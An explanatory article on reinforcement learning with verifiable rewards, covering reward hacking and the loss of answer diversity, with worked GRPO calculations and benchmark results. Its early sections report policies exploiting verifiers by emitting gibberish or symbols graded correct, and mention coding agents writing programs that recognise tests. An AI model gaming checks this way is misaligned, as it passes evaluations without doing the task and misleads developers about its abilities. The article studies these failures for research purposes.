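# Reward hacking and loss of output diversity under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

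## How training on automatically checked answers works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the right attempts more likely. The method suits mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with the known one, and programming, where it can run the code against tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with driving the recent progress of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

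Researchers now regularly see two side effects of this method. Some models learn to pass the check without doing the task (*reward hacking*). Others keep giving correct answers, but those answers become more alike or less like human writing. Both problems start from what the check measures, and a single round of training is enough to see how.

### From imitation to reward

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. It produces an output by sampling one token at a time, and the probability of that output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the outputs it could write for a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, viewed as this distribution, is called the *policy*.

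The older way to reshape that distribution is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers collect *demonstrations*, example outputs usually written by people, and raise the probability that the model reproduces them token by token. A demonstration specifies every aspect of the output, including its content, length, order of steps and tone. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right in the Right Way* that the model can match the surface of the examples and still generalise poorly. For example, it may learn what correct programs look like without getting much better at writing them.

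In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own outputs, called *rollouts*, and learns from a numerical reward instead of a target text. Before RLVR, that reward usually came from a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) replaced the reward model with a program, the *verifier*, and gave the method its name. The paper acknowledges earlier work that trained on checked answers for mathematics alone. *Tülu 3* extended the method to a wider range of tasks and made it part of a general training recipe.

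Their verifiers were simple. The training set held 7,473 grade-school word problems and 7,500 competition problems, for which the program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. Another 14,973 prompts carried a constraint that a program can test, such as a minimum length. A correct output earned 10 points and an incorrect one nothing. From this reward the training objective subtracts a *KL penalty*:

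objective = reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the policy with a reference model, a copy of the policy from before this stage of training, and the coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes the difference. Without such a penalty, a policy could improve at arithmetic while its other abilities decline. Lambert and colleagues saw signs of this. Their smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the grade-school test. Some runs reached 89.4%, but those models tended to do worse elsewhere. When the researchers lowered β, the policy drifted further from the reference model, and its average score over all the tests typically fell.

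### One training step, with numbers

*Tülu 3* used an algorithm that trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. The common choice since then has been group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't use that network and instead compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it to train the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

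Suppose a policy is given the problem of finding the smallest positive integer that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 5. It writes eight rollouts, and three of them end in the correct answer, 11. In the first, the policy counts upwards through the candidates until a number fits. In the second, it turns the two conditions into equations and solves them. In the third, it gets the algebra wrong and then guesses 11. The other five rollouts end in wrong numbers.

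The verifier compares only the final number, so the three passing rollouts receive a reward of 1 and the other five receive 0. The group mean is 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting it leaves +0.625 for each pass and −0.375 for each fail. GRPO then divides these by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, about 0.484, to get *advantages* of +1.29 and −0.77. The algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. The advantage applies to the whole rollout, so training reinforces the incorrect algebra in the third rollout as much as the guess that gave the correct answer.

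The size of the push depends on how the rest of the group did:

| Rollouts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none |

When few rollouts in a group succeed, GRPO strongly raises the probability of those that do. When all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group contributes nothing to the update. GRPO also limits how much a batch of rollouts can change the policy. It tracks the ratio of a rollout's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the direction the reward favors, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective.

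To train one 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs for each of 32 questions at every step, or 512 in total. It set the KL coefficient to 0.001, which makes the penalty for drifting from the reference model small. By the formula in *DeepSeek-R1*, an output that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference model has a penalty of about 0.19, which the coefficient reduces to about 0.0002, compared with advantages of around 1. In a run like this, the verifier's rewards therefore determine nearly all of the changes to the model. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model drifted more than how far.

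The same eight rollouts give a rough estimate of how capable the policy is. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, write p for the probability that the policy solves a given problem in one try. The chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 3/8 chance (p) of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 37.5% and its pass@8 is about 98%. Benchmark scores average pass@k over many problems, and two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely at larger k. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 above 99%, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has 50% at every k. The average reward from a pass/fail verifier is pass@1, as Chen and colleagues note, so it does not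 distinguish these two models.

### Why DeepSeek preferred rules to a learned judge

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward came from two fixed rules. The accuracy rule compared the final answer with the known correct answer, or ran code against test cases. The format rule required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

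*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for leaving neural reward models out of R1-Zero's training. A policy may learn to exploit such a model during large-scale training, and retraining the model takes extra computing power and complicates the process. The researchers had the same objection to models that grade each step of a solution, and added that it is hard to define a step or to tell whether an intermediate one is correct. Their results with helpfulness, which no simple rule can grade, supported this worry about exploitation. When they trained against a learned helpfulness model, its reward kept rising while the policy's results on competitive programming problems fell.

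*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares policies trained on mathematics problems with different verifiers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o independently graded fresh answers to 1,000 training problems. The score used in training is the *proxy reward*, and a stricter score that measures the intended task, here GPT-4o's grade, is the *gold reward*. When the verifier was a fine-tuned language model, the two rewards moved together for about 450 training iterations and then diverged widely. In most of the exploits, the policy produced a single symbol or gibberish, which the verifier accepted as a correct answer. The rule-based verifier showed no such instability. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so its grades are an imperfect gold reward, but the marks given for gibberish leave little doubt that the policy was exploiting the verifier.

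A model can still hack a reward based on automatic checks if the checks are incomplete. A compiler establishes that a program is well formed, and a test suite checks its behaviour at a limited number of points. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) claimed that anchoring the reward to ground truth "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking", since a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. This is close to right for a proof checker, provided the statement to be proved is the one people care about, but too strong for ordinary software. The survey's 2026 revision warns in the same section that the model will exploit the gaps where tests are not exhaustive.

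*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measures reward hacking by comparing flawed verifiers with an exact one. The researchers built seven degraded versions of the exact verifier, each with a fault at one stage, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version while the exact verifier also scored every rollout. This let them compare proxy and gold reward at each step, whereas most earlier work had to infer hacking from tests run afterwards. Training against one lenient, or "optimistic", verifier lowered the policy's true reward in every replication compared with a control run on the exact reward, and the loss was statistically significant in most of them. A second lenient verifier, built differently, led to even worse hacking. The setting is narrow, since few real tasks have an exact check to compare against, but the results make it hard to believe that a check is safe just because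 it is automatic.

### The trouble with R1-Zero's prose

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, a problem unrelated to cheating. They mixed several languages within one response and often lacked formatting that would help readers find the result. Neither of the two rules checked for these problems, so an answer reached through a mix of English and Chinese earned the same reward as one reached in English alone.

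DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in four stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long worked solutions in a readable layout, each ending in a summary. It then applied reinforcement learning, adding to the accuracy reward a language-consistency reward, which was the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. Next, the researchers sampled solutions from the trained model and kept the correct ones, except those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. They used the remaining 600,000 or so, along with about 200,000 examples from writing, translation and other tasks, for another round of supervised fine-tuning. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, with rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks and learned reward models for general requests.

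*DeepSeek-R1* includes a test of the language reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward but remained stable with it. The reward left accuracy in mathematics about the same and slightly lowered accuracy in coding. This fix depended on the fault happening to be obvious to anyone who read the output and measurable by counting words.

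### What a pass leaves open

The three rollouts that ended in 11 all received an advantage of 1.29, although one used counting, one used equations and one was a guess. The reward is the same regardless of which correct output the policy gave, how it wrote that output, or whether the output passed the check for the intended reason.

Counting and solving equations are two *solution modes*, meaning distinct correct answers or methods for the same problem. Chen and colleagues write the success probability p as the sum of the probabilities of all correct outputs, and the expected reward depends only on that sum. A policy that counts 30% of the time and solves equations 30% of the time therefore earns the same expected reward as one that counts 60% of the time and has no other mode. Equal rewards leave the policy free to explore different modes, which Srivastava and Aggarwal consider an advantage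 of rewarding outcomes, but they do nothing to preserve the modes it already has. In practice, policies often settle on a few modes, for reasons the puzzles in the next section illustrate. This narrowing is called *diversity collapse* or, in many papers, "mode collapse".

The style of an output can get worse under RLVR even when a problem has only one correct answer. Damani and colleagues write that RLVR specifies what success means but "says nothing about how it is achieved". R1-Zero's mixed languages are one example. Another is a bug fix that replaces a whole function where a programmer would have changed one line. Both versions pass the tests, but only the one-line change is pleasant to review. Later sections cover measurements of this loss of style, along with the loss of variety, in programs and stories.

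The guessed 11 is different because the rollout did not solve the problem. It is a *false positive*, a wrong or unintended output that the verifier accepts. Srivastava and Aggarwal observe that a lucky guess and a rigorous proof are mathematically identical to the optimiser. One such guess does little harm, but when there is a reliable way to produce false positives, training reinforces it like any other successful method. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognises the tests. Earning a high reward in a way the task's designer did not intend is called reward hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* defines it more narrowly, requiring the trained reward to rise while the true objective falls. This definition is easier to measure, but it excludes a policy that takes shortcuts without any visible drop in its gold reward.

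False positives call for different remedies than losses of variety or faults of style. More tests, or tests the policy cannot tamper with, can remove false positives. They do not restore variety or improve style, because the outputs with those problems are correct and even a perfect verifier would pass them. An extra measurement may fix a fault of style, as it did with the language mixing. Variety is harder to restore because it is a property of a set of outputs, and an ordinary verifier scores each output separately.

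## Puzzles with many right answers, and why training settles on one

To test whether training narrows the range of a model's correct answers, researchers need problems with several right answers and a reliable way to tell those answers apart. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a set of puzzles built for this purpose. The puzzles' verifiers return whether an answer is correct and, if so, which of the correct answers it is, but the reward depends only on whether it is correct.

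In one puzzle, the model has to colour a graph with six vertices and six edges, using colours 1, 2 and 3, so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Vertices 1, 4 and 6 already have colours 2, 1 and 2, and the model has to fill in vertices 2, 3 and 5. Vertex 2 touches only vertex 1, so it can take colour 1 or 3. Vertices 3 and 5 touch each other and vertex 6, so one of them must take colour 1 and the other colour 3. That leaves four correct answers, which the model writes as 113, 131, 313 and 331.

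Graph colouring is one of five domains:

| Domain | Task | Two correct answers differ when | Known modes per problem: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Complete a partial colouring | Any vertex has a different colour | 6.3 (4–12) |
| Countdown | Reach a target using each given number once | The calculations differ by more than the order of terms in a sum or product | 4.5 (2–8) |
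| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The functions return different divisors | 229 (16–1,512) |
| MathIR | Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | The equation passes through different intermediate forms | 5 (always 5) |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | The sets of ingredients differ | 18 (8–40) |

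In Countdown and MathIR, the modes are different ways to reach the same result. For example, a model can make 18 from 3, 6 and 9 by adding all three or by computing 9 × 6 ÷ 3. In the Python domain, the modes are combinations of choices, one for each input. For the inputs 18, 82, 91 and 93, the function may return any of four divisors of 18 and either of two divisors for each of the other numbers, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes.

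The counts in the table are for the easiest of five difficulty levels, each with 384 training problems and 128 test problems per domain. A program identifies the modes, so ModeBench doesn't need a second model to judge whether two answers really differ. The setup is somewhat artificial because the training prompts ask for a bare answer with no written reasoning. The benchmark therefore measures variety in answers and executable steps, but provides little evidence about variety in how a model reasons.

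### Measuring variety apart from accuracy

Let q_c be the share of a policy's correct answers to a puzzle that belong to mode c. d'Aliberti and colleagues measure variety by *pairwise correct-mode diversity* (PCMD), the chance that two correct answers drawn at random belong to different modes:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

A policy that spreads its correct answers evenly over the four colourings has a PCMD of 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75. If 97% of its correct answers are 113 and the other three colourings get 1% each, the PCMD is 1 − (0.97² + 3 × 0.01²), or about 0.06. The effective number of modes, 1/(1 − PCMD), is 4 for the even split and 1.06 for the lopsided one.

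Counting the different correct answers in eight samples would be simpler, but that count rises with accuracy. A policy that is right 10% of the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over the four colourings produces an average of 0.73 different correct colourings in eight samples, because most of the samples are wrong. If training raises its accuracy to 95% and shifts its correct answers to the lopsided split, the average count rises to 1.22, which suggests more diversity even though PCMD has dropped from 0.75 to 0.06.

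PCMD needs at least two correct answers to a problem, so problems that a policy rarely solves drop out of the average. The figures before and after training may therefore cover different problems.

### What happened to the modes

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained open models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, sampling 16 rollouts per problem over eight passes through the training set. They used GRPO and two of its relatives: Dr.GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL, which gives each success more weight when successes are rare. For the largest of the three models, Qwen2.5-3B, five domains and three algorithms make 15 comparisons, each averaged over several random seeds. PCMD fell in 14 of them. In the Python domain, the untrained model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr.GRPO, that number was as low as 22.

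With GRPO and Dr.GRPO, the smallest model's average PCMD fell by about 99%, compared with 51–65% for the two larger models. On the Python puzzles, eight samples from the untrained model were nearly always eight different strings. By the end of all five Dr.GRPO runs, the model wrote the same string eight times for every problem. Only 1.5% of its training groups had contained both passes and fails, so the rest contributed nothing to the update. These runs are an extreme case and partly reflect a small model that was learning very little.

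The researchers also tested seven commercially hosted models available in September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. These models solved nearly all the puzzles once the grader ignored differences in formatting, yet their effective number of modes averaged between 1.17 and 1.47. On the third level of graph colouring, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, and 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If the answers had been spread evenly over the known colourings, about 19% of the pairs would have been identical.

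Sampling the model repeatedly produced surprisingly few different answers. The researchers drew 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 480 problems. On graph colouring, these included between 1.7 and 2.6 different colourings per problem, depending on the level. In the Python domain, where problems had between 222 and 355 known modes on average, the answers covered between 1.3 and 3.8. The gap was smaller on PantryPlan, where the answers included 5 to 7 different sets of ingredients out of 16 or 17.

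These figures describe finished products, and nobody outside the companies can compare the same models before and after reinforcement learning, so they do not show what caused the concentration. Some of the concentration also depends on the prompt. Removing hints about the order of operations from the MathIR prompts raised the number of modes in eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol by almost one. A higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, raised the number of different correct answers from the same model but lowered its accuracy. For Kimi K3, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 97% to 21%. Combining answers from two models was a safer way to get variety. Each of the 21 possible pairs gave more modes than the average of its two members.

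### The reward does not pick a winner

It is tempting to blame the reward for this narrowing, but the mathematics of the training objective points elsewhere. The policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty has a known form, in which β is the penalty's coefficient:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy thus multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward. Two answers with the same reward get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the reference model.

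Suppose the reference model gives 113 a probability of 0.3, 331 a probability of 0.2, and one wrong answer the remaining 0.5. With β = 0.1, the exponential multiplies the probability of each correct answer by about 22,000. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 then gives 0.6 for 113, 0.4 for 331 and almost nothing for the wrong answer. The odds of 113 to 331 are 3 to 2 both before and after training, and the PCMD stays at 0.48. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, therefore describe RLVR at this optimum as a filter, which moves probability from rejected answers to accepted ones and leaves the mixture of accepted answers unchanged.

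GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, nevertheless attribute the collapse to the objective. The conference version shows that with weak regularisation and equal rewards, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated. This is compatible with fixed odds. If the reference model gives one colouring a thousand times the probability of another, so does the optimum, and even perfect training would preserve that ratio. Any small difference in reward also gets exponentiated. With β at 0.001, an advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The objective can therefore explain why a trained policy is narrow when its starting point was narrow or its rewards were slightly unequal, but not why diversity falls below its starting level on puzzles where every correct answer earns exactly 1.

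A neural network may also be unable to represent the filtered distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a family of models that includes the reference model but not the filtered distribution. Within such a family, as β shrinks, any gain in the pass rate eventually outweighs closeness to the reference model, so training favors a narrow policy that is right slightly more often over a varied one. This prediction is qualitative, and it holds even when all correct answers earn the same reward.

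### Why the likelier answer pulls ahead

Training does not jump to the optimum. It takes many small steps, and those steps don't preserve the odds. The simplest model of the process gives each answer a its own adjustable score z_a and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

π_a = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Let V be the pass rate, the total probability of the correct answers. A plain policy-gradient step changes each score in proportion to its effect on V, which is

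∂V/∂z_a = π_a (r_a − V)

For a correct answer, r_a is 1 and the score rises by π_a(1 − V) times the step size. The factor π_a appears because the policy learns from its own samples, and a likelier answer comes up more often. Under softmax, the logarithm of the odds of two answers is the difference between their scores. For two correct answers, subtracting one change from the other gives the drift that Li, Pandey and Chen state, apart from a constant for the number of prompts:

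d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

This is positive whenever the first answer is more likely than the second and the policy still makes mistakes. The filter would add the same amount to both scores, whereas a gradient step adds more to the higher score.

In the example, 113 has probability 0.3, 331 has 0.2 and the wrong answer has 0.5, so V is 0.5. The score of 113 rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and that of 331 by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, while the wrong answer's score falls by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.363, 0.230 and 0.406. Both correct answers are more likely than before, and the pass rate has risen from 50% to 59%. But the ratio of 113's probability to 331's has also risen, from 1.50 to 1.58.

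A single step makes little difference. Following the same rule in very small steps until the policy is almost always right gives these figures:

| Pass rate | Share of correct answers that are 113 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 69% | 0.43 |
| 99% | 83% | 0.29 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 0.13 |

Much of the diversity loss comes late, when there is little accuracy left to gain. The factor 1 − V slows the drift as errors become rare, but 113's lead keeps growing as long as any errors remain, and its probability approaches 1 in the limit. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that Dr.GRPO and MaxRL push the scores in the same average direction at different speeds, so in this simple model both follow the path in the table. A real network uses the same parameters for all answers and prompts instead of keeping a separate score for each answer, which can strengthen or weaken the drift.

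Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, also trace the pressure to training on expected reward. In their view, a KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning. They propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the advantage that likely outcomes get from coming up more often.

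### When two answers start level

If 113 and 331 both start at 0.25, the formula gives a drift of zero, so on average neither gains on the other. But each update is based on a sample. A group of 16 rollouts contains four of each on average, while a particular group might contain six of one and two of the other. The update then favours the more frequent answer, and from then on the drift favours it too.

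Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated this case with a policy over 300 possible responses. Two modes of 20 correct responses each began with equal probability. With groups of 8, 16 or 32 rollouts, the modes' probabilities diverged over training, generally more so for smaller groups. In the calculation without sampling noise, they stayed equal. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, found the same in a similar toy model, where GRPO started with equal probabilities and collapsed to an arbitrary correct answer.

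Theorists do not fully agree on how much noise contributes to this narrowing. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which GRPO favors no correct answer over another on average, and random variation between batches is enough to make the policy settle on a few of them. The model's equation is of the Wright–Fisher type, which population geneticists use to describe how one variant of a gene can take over by chance. Both accounts predict the same end state, but they differ on whether an answer that starts with a higher probability comes to dominate reliably or only more often than not.

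A mode that has lost probability seldom regains it. If its probability falls to 1%, a group of 16 rollouts has only a 15% chance of containing it, and training cannot reinforce an answer the policy doesn't produce. In a second simulation, Li, Galhotra and Cardie ran 900 trials, some with modes of unequal size. In 832 of them, a mode became so rare within 1,000 steps that its expected count per group fell below one. Only 2.6% of those modes rose back above that threshold in the next 200 updates.

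### Replaying one example of each mode

The remedy of d'Aliberti and colleagues lets the policy keep learning from a rare mode without having to rediscover it. The first time the policy finds a new correct mode for a training problem, the algorithm stores that answer in a buffer, which holds up to 16 modes per problem. At each later update, it picks one problem's buffer and raises the probability of every stored answer, as in supervised fine-tuning. The answers get equal weight, regardless of how often the policy has found each mode. The researchers call the method Re:Max when they add it to MaxRL and Re:Dr when they add it to Dr.GRPO.

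In the softmax model, replay pushes a stored mode's score by λ(1/k − π), where k is the number of stored modes, π is the mode's current probability and λ is the weight on replay. If the buffer holds two modes and one has dropped to a probability of 0.01, replay pushes that mode's score by 0.49λ, which is close to the maximum. At a pass rate of 90%, ordinary training pushes it by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and this push shrinks toward zero as the mode gets rarer.

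The researchers took replay apart to see which component mattered. The following averages are for the 0.5-billion-parameter model over the five domains:

| Training method | Pass@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO alone | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Replay of past successes, in proportion to how often they occurred | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Re:Dr storing only the first mode found | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Re:Dr storing one example per mode | 0.80 | 0.37 |

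Surprisingly, storing a single success per problem, with no balancing between modes (third row), produced 58% of the gain in diversity and most of the gain in accuracy. So part of the benefit comes from having a success to learn from when all 16 rollouts fail. Balancing the modes adds to that benefit. In a separate test, weighting modes equally rather than by frequency gave about 0.3 more modes per problem in eight samples, with no detectable effect on accuracy. Giving Dr.GRPO 50% more rollouts, through either longer training or larger groups, did not close the gap.

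Other methods try to spread the policy out by changing the rewards or advantages of the current rollouts. Compared with Dr.GRPO on the same small model, Re:Max raised average PCMD by 0.32. GAPO, which gives rarer modes in a group a higher reward, raised it by 0.23 and did best on PantryPlan. SetPO, which rewards each rollout for what it adds to the variety of its group, raised it by 0.07. The remaining methods gained 0.02 or less. These included Lochab and colleagues' UCPO, which shifts advantage towards under-represented correct responses. UCPO did much better in their own tests on competition mathematics, where it raised the variety of equations in correct solutions by up to 45%. d'Aliberti and colleagues did not tune the rival methods for ModeBench, so the comparison probably favours replay somewhat.

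Diversity bonuses can be less effective than expected because GRPO compares rollouts only within a group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyzes a bonus that depends on how different two rollouts are. In a group of two, both rollouts get the same bonus, which cancels completely when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Two different correct answers therefore get an advantage of zero, as do two copies of one correct answer. In larger groups part of the bonus survives, but it can only act on modes that appear in the group.

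A KL penalty is the other obvious alternative to replay, and it works better on some puzzles. On PantryPlan, the untrained model already had a PCMD of 0.91. After training with a strong penalty (β = 0.3), its PCMD was 0.93 and its pass@8 was 0.83, both higher than Re:Dr's. On MathIR, the same penalty limited pass@8 to 0.21, against 0.82 for Re:Dr. The penalty preserves the model's initial mistakes along with its initial variety, whereas replay preserves the modes that training finds.

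Results for a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, are more limited, covering only four domains with one run of each. Average pass@8 was 0.79 with Re:Max and 0.45 with MaxRL. On PantryPlan, though, the two methods were almost equally accurate, and Re:Max's outputs were slightly less varied.

### The verifier has to name the modes

Mode replay requires a verifier that can identify which solution it has accepted, and most verifiers cannot. An answer key for a mathematics problem treats every valid derivation of 11 as the same solution, so the buffer holds one entry and there is nothing to balance. When d'Aliberti and colleagues added replay to MaxRL on standard mathematics benchmarks, it made little difference.

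Measured diversity also depends on which answers count as different. In the Python domain, one function might return 7 for the input 91 and another might return 13, but both could be said to have found the same factorisation, 7 × 13. Counting such pairs as one mode reduced Re:Dr's advantage over Dr.GRPO on the second level from 0.43 extra modes in eight samples to 0.08, so much of the apparent variety came from swapping a divisor for its partner. With a neutral prompt, most of the advantage remained after merging, so the result also depends on the prompt's wording.

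Li, Galhotra and Cardie's method, TAR, does not need named modes. Before training, it samples 128 solutions to each problem from the base model, discards the wrong ones, and keeps up to three that are far apart according to a text-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. During training, TAR replays a stored solution only if the policy has become less likely to write it than the base model was. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 37.9% on the first try when trained with plain GRPO and 41.2% with TAR. TAR also recovered about two fifths of the equation variety that GRPO had lost.

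Replaying the stored solutions constantly preserved slightly more of that variety but lowered first-try accuracy to 37.6%, apparently because the continual imitation held the policy too close to its starting point. TAR relies on the distance between embeddings, which is only a rough guide to whether two solutions use different methods. Neither form of replay can restore a mode that was never sampled.

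### When a lost answer matters

Someone who wants one valid colouring loses nothing if the model always gives the same one, and some narrowing is even welcome. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) point out that a policy can become more predictable by making fewer mistakes, by wording the same solution more uniformly, or by dropping whole strategies. Only dropping strategies removes correct methods, and they call it harmful only if the model also solves fewer problems over many attempts or does worse on unfamiliar ones. They trained models of two sizes with six RLVR algorithms and found some loss of strategies in every trained model they could measure. Their evidence linking this loss to solving fewer problems was only exploratory, and they ran each configuration once.

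Losing diversity matters in practice when the requirements change. Suppose a user asks for eight colourings and then learns that vertex 2 cannot have colour 1. If all eight answers are 113, none of them is usable. Lochab and colleagues prove that spreading probability evenly over the correct answers gives the best protection against losing any fixed number of them. With four colourings at 25% each, removing any one leaves 75% of the probability that was on correct answers, whereas with the 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% split, removing the most likely colouring leaves only 3%.

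d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this by withdrawing an option from each puzzle after the model had answered, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checking whether any of four correct answers still worked. Re:Dr's answers survived more often than Dr.GRPO's, by 20 percentage points on graph colouring and by 8 to 10 points on Countdown, Python and PantryPlan. On MathIR, where replay had added almost no variety, the difference was close to zero. Re:Max gave smaller gains over MaxRL, and when the researchers withdrew two options at once it did worse on Countdown. Replay changes the whole policy, so these gains may not come from variety alone, but the near-zero result on MathIR fits the idea that variety does most of the work.

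More worryingly, the loss of strategies may eventually reduce accuracy. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained two families of models with five RLVR recipes and saw accuracy improve for a while, then fall abruptly. By one measure, the rollouts' gradients became more similar before each fall. Huang and colleagues argue that training concentrates the policy on a single strategy per problem, while good accuracy across many problems requires a minimum variety of strategies, so the two must eventually conflict. In their runs, they prevented the collapse by training on prompts that suggested different methods and using a term that balanced progress between those methods. Penalties for moving away from the reference model did not prevent it.

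The proof rests on strong assumptions about step sizes and solution lengths, and a similar warning sign could precede a breakdown with another cause. ModeBench contains one such breakdown. On MathIR, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with MaxRL reached a pass@8 of 0.37 and then fell to zero, and at the end none of its 4,096 answers was correct. The same model trained with Re:Max finished at 0.74, but its PCMD was only 0.02, which means it used essentially one solution per problem. In that run, regular training on a past success seems to have been enough to prevent the collapse.

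## Mathematics models that improve on the first try and lose ground over many tries

Researchers usually measure loss of diversity in competition mathematics indirectly, through pass@k at large k, because checking answers against a key doesn't show which method produced them. A model that uses several approaches to a hard problem is more likely to solve it at least once in 256 tries than a model that makes nearly the same attempt every time.

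### Base models catch up and overtake

Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on benchmarks ranging from grade-school problems to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

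Yue and colleagues also compared which problems one 7-billion-parameter model solved before and after training. With 1,024 samples for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the base model solved every problem the trained model solved, plus four more. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 3.6% were solved only by the base model and 1.0% only by the trained model.

A simple example shows how a model can do much better on the first try and still do worse over many tries. Suppose the base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. Average pass@256 falls from more than 99% to 61%, because the base model almost always solves the hard problem within 256 tries and the trained model usually doesn't.

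AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a thousand tries might guess the right one. Yue and colleagues checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand and found at least one sound derivation for most of the problems. They also found that the base model already gave high probability to the kind of solution the trained model wrote. They concluded that RLVR makes a model quicker to find reasoning it already had but adds no new reasoning, and that the base model limits what its trained version can solve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did raise that limit.

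### One success in eight is already enough

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k declines at large k but reject this conclusion. Their argument starts from the number of rollouts. Suppose training samples eight solutions to a problem and one is correct. The estimated success rate is 1/8, which gives

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256

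This pass@256 is only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ below 1, so it has almost no room to improve. Further updates on the problem can raise pass@1, but their only effect relevant to pass@256 is to concentrate the policy on the solutions it already prefers, through the drift that the puzzles illustrated. Yuan and colleagues use the term *overtraining* for continuing to train on a problem after its contribution to the chosen measure has levelled off.

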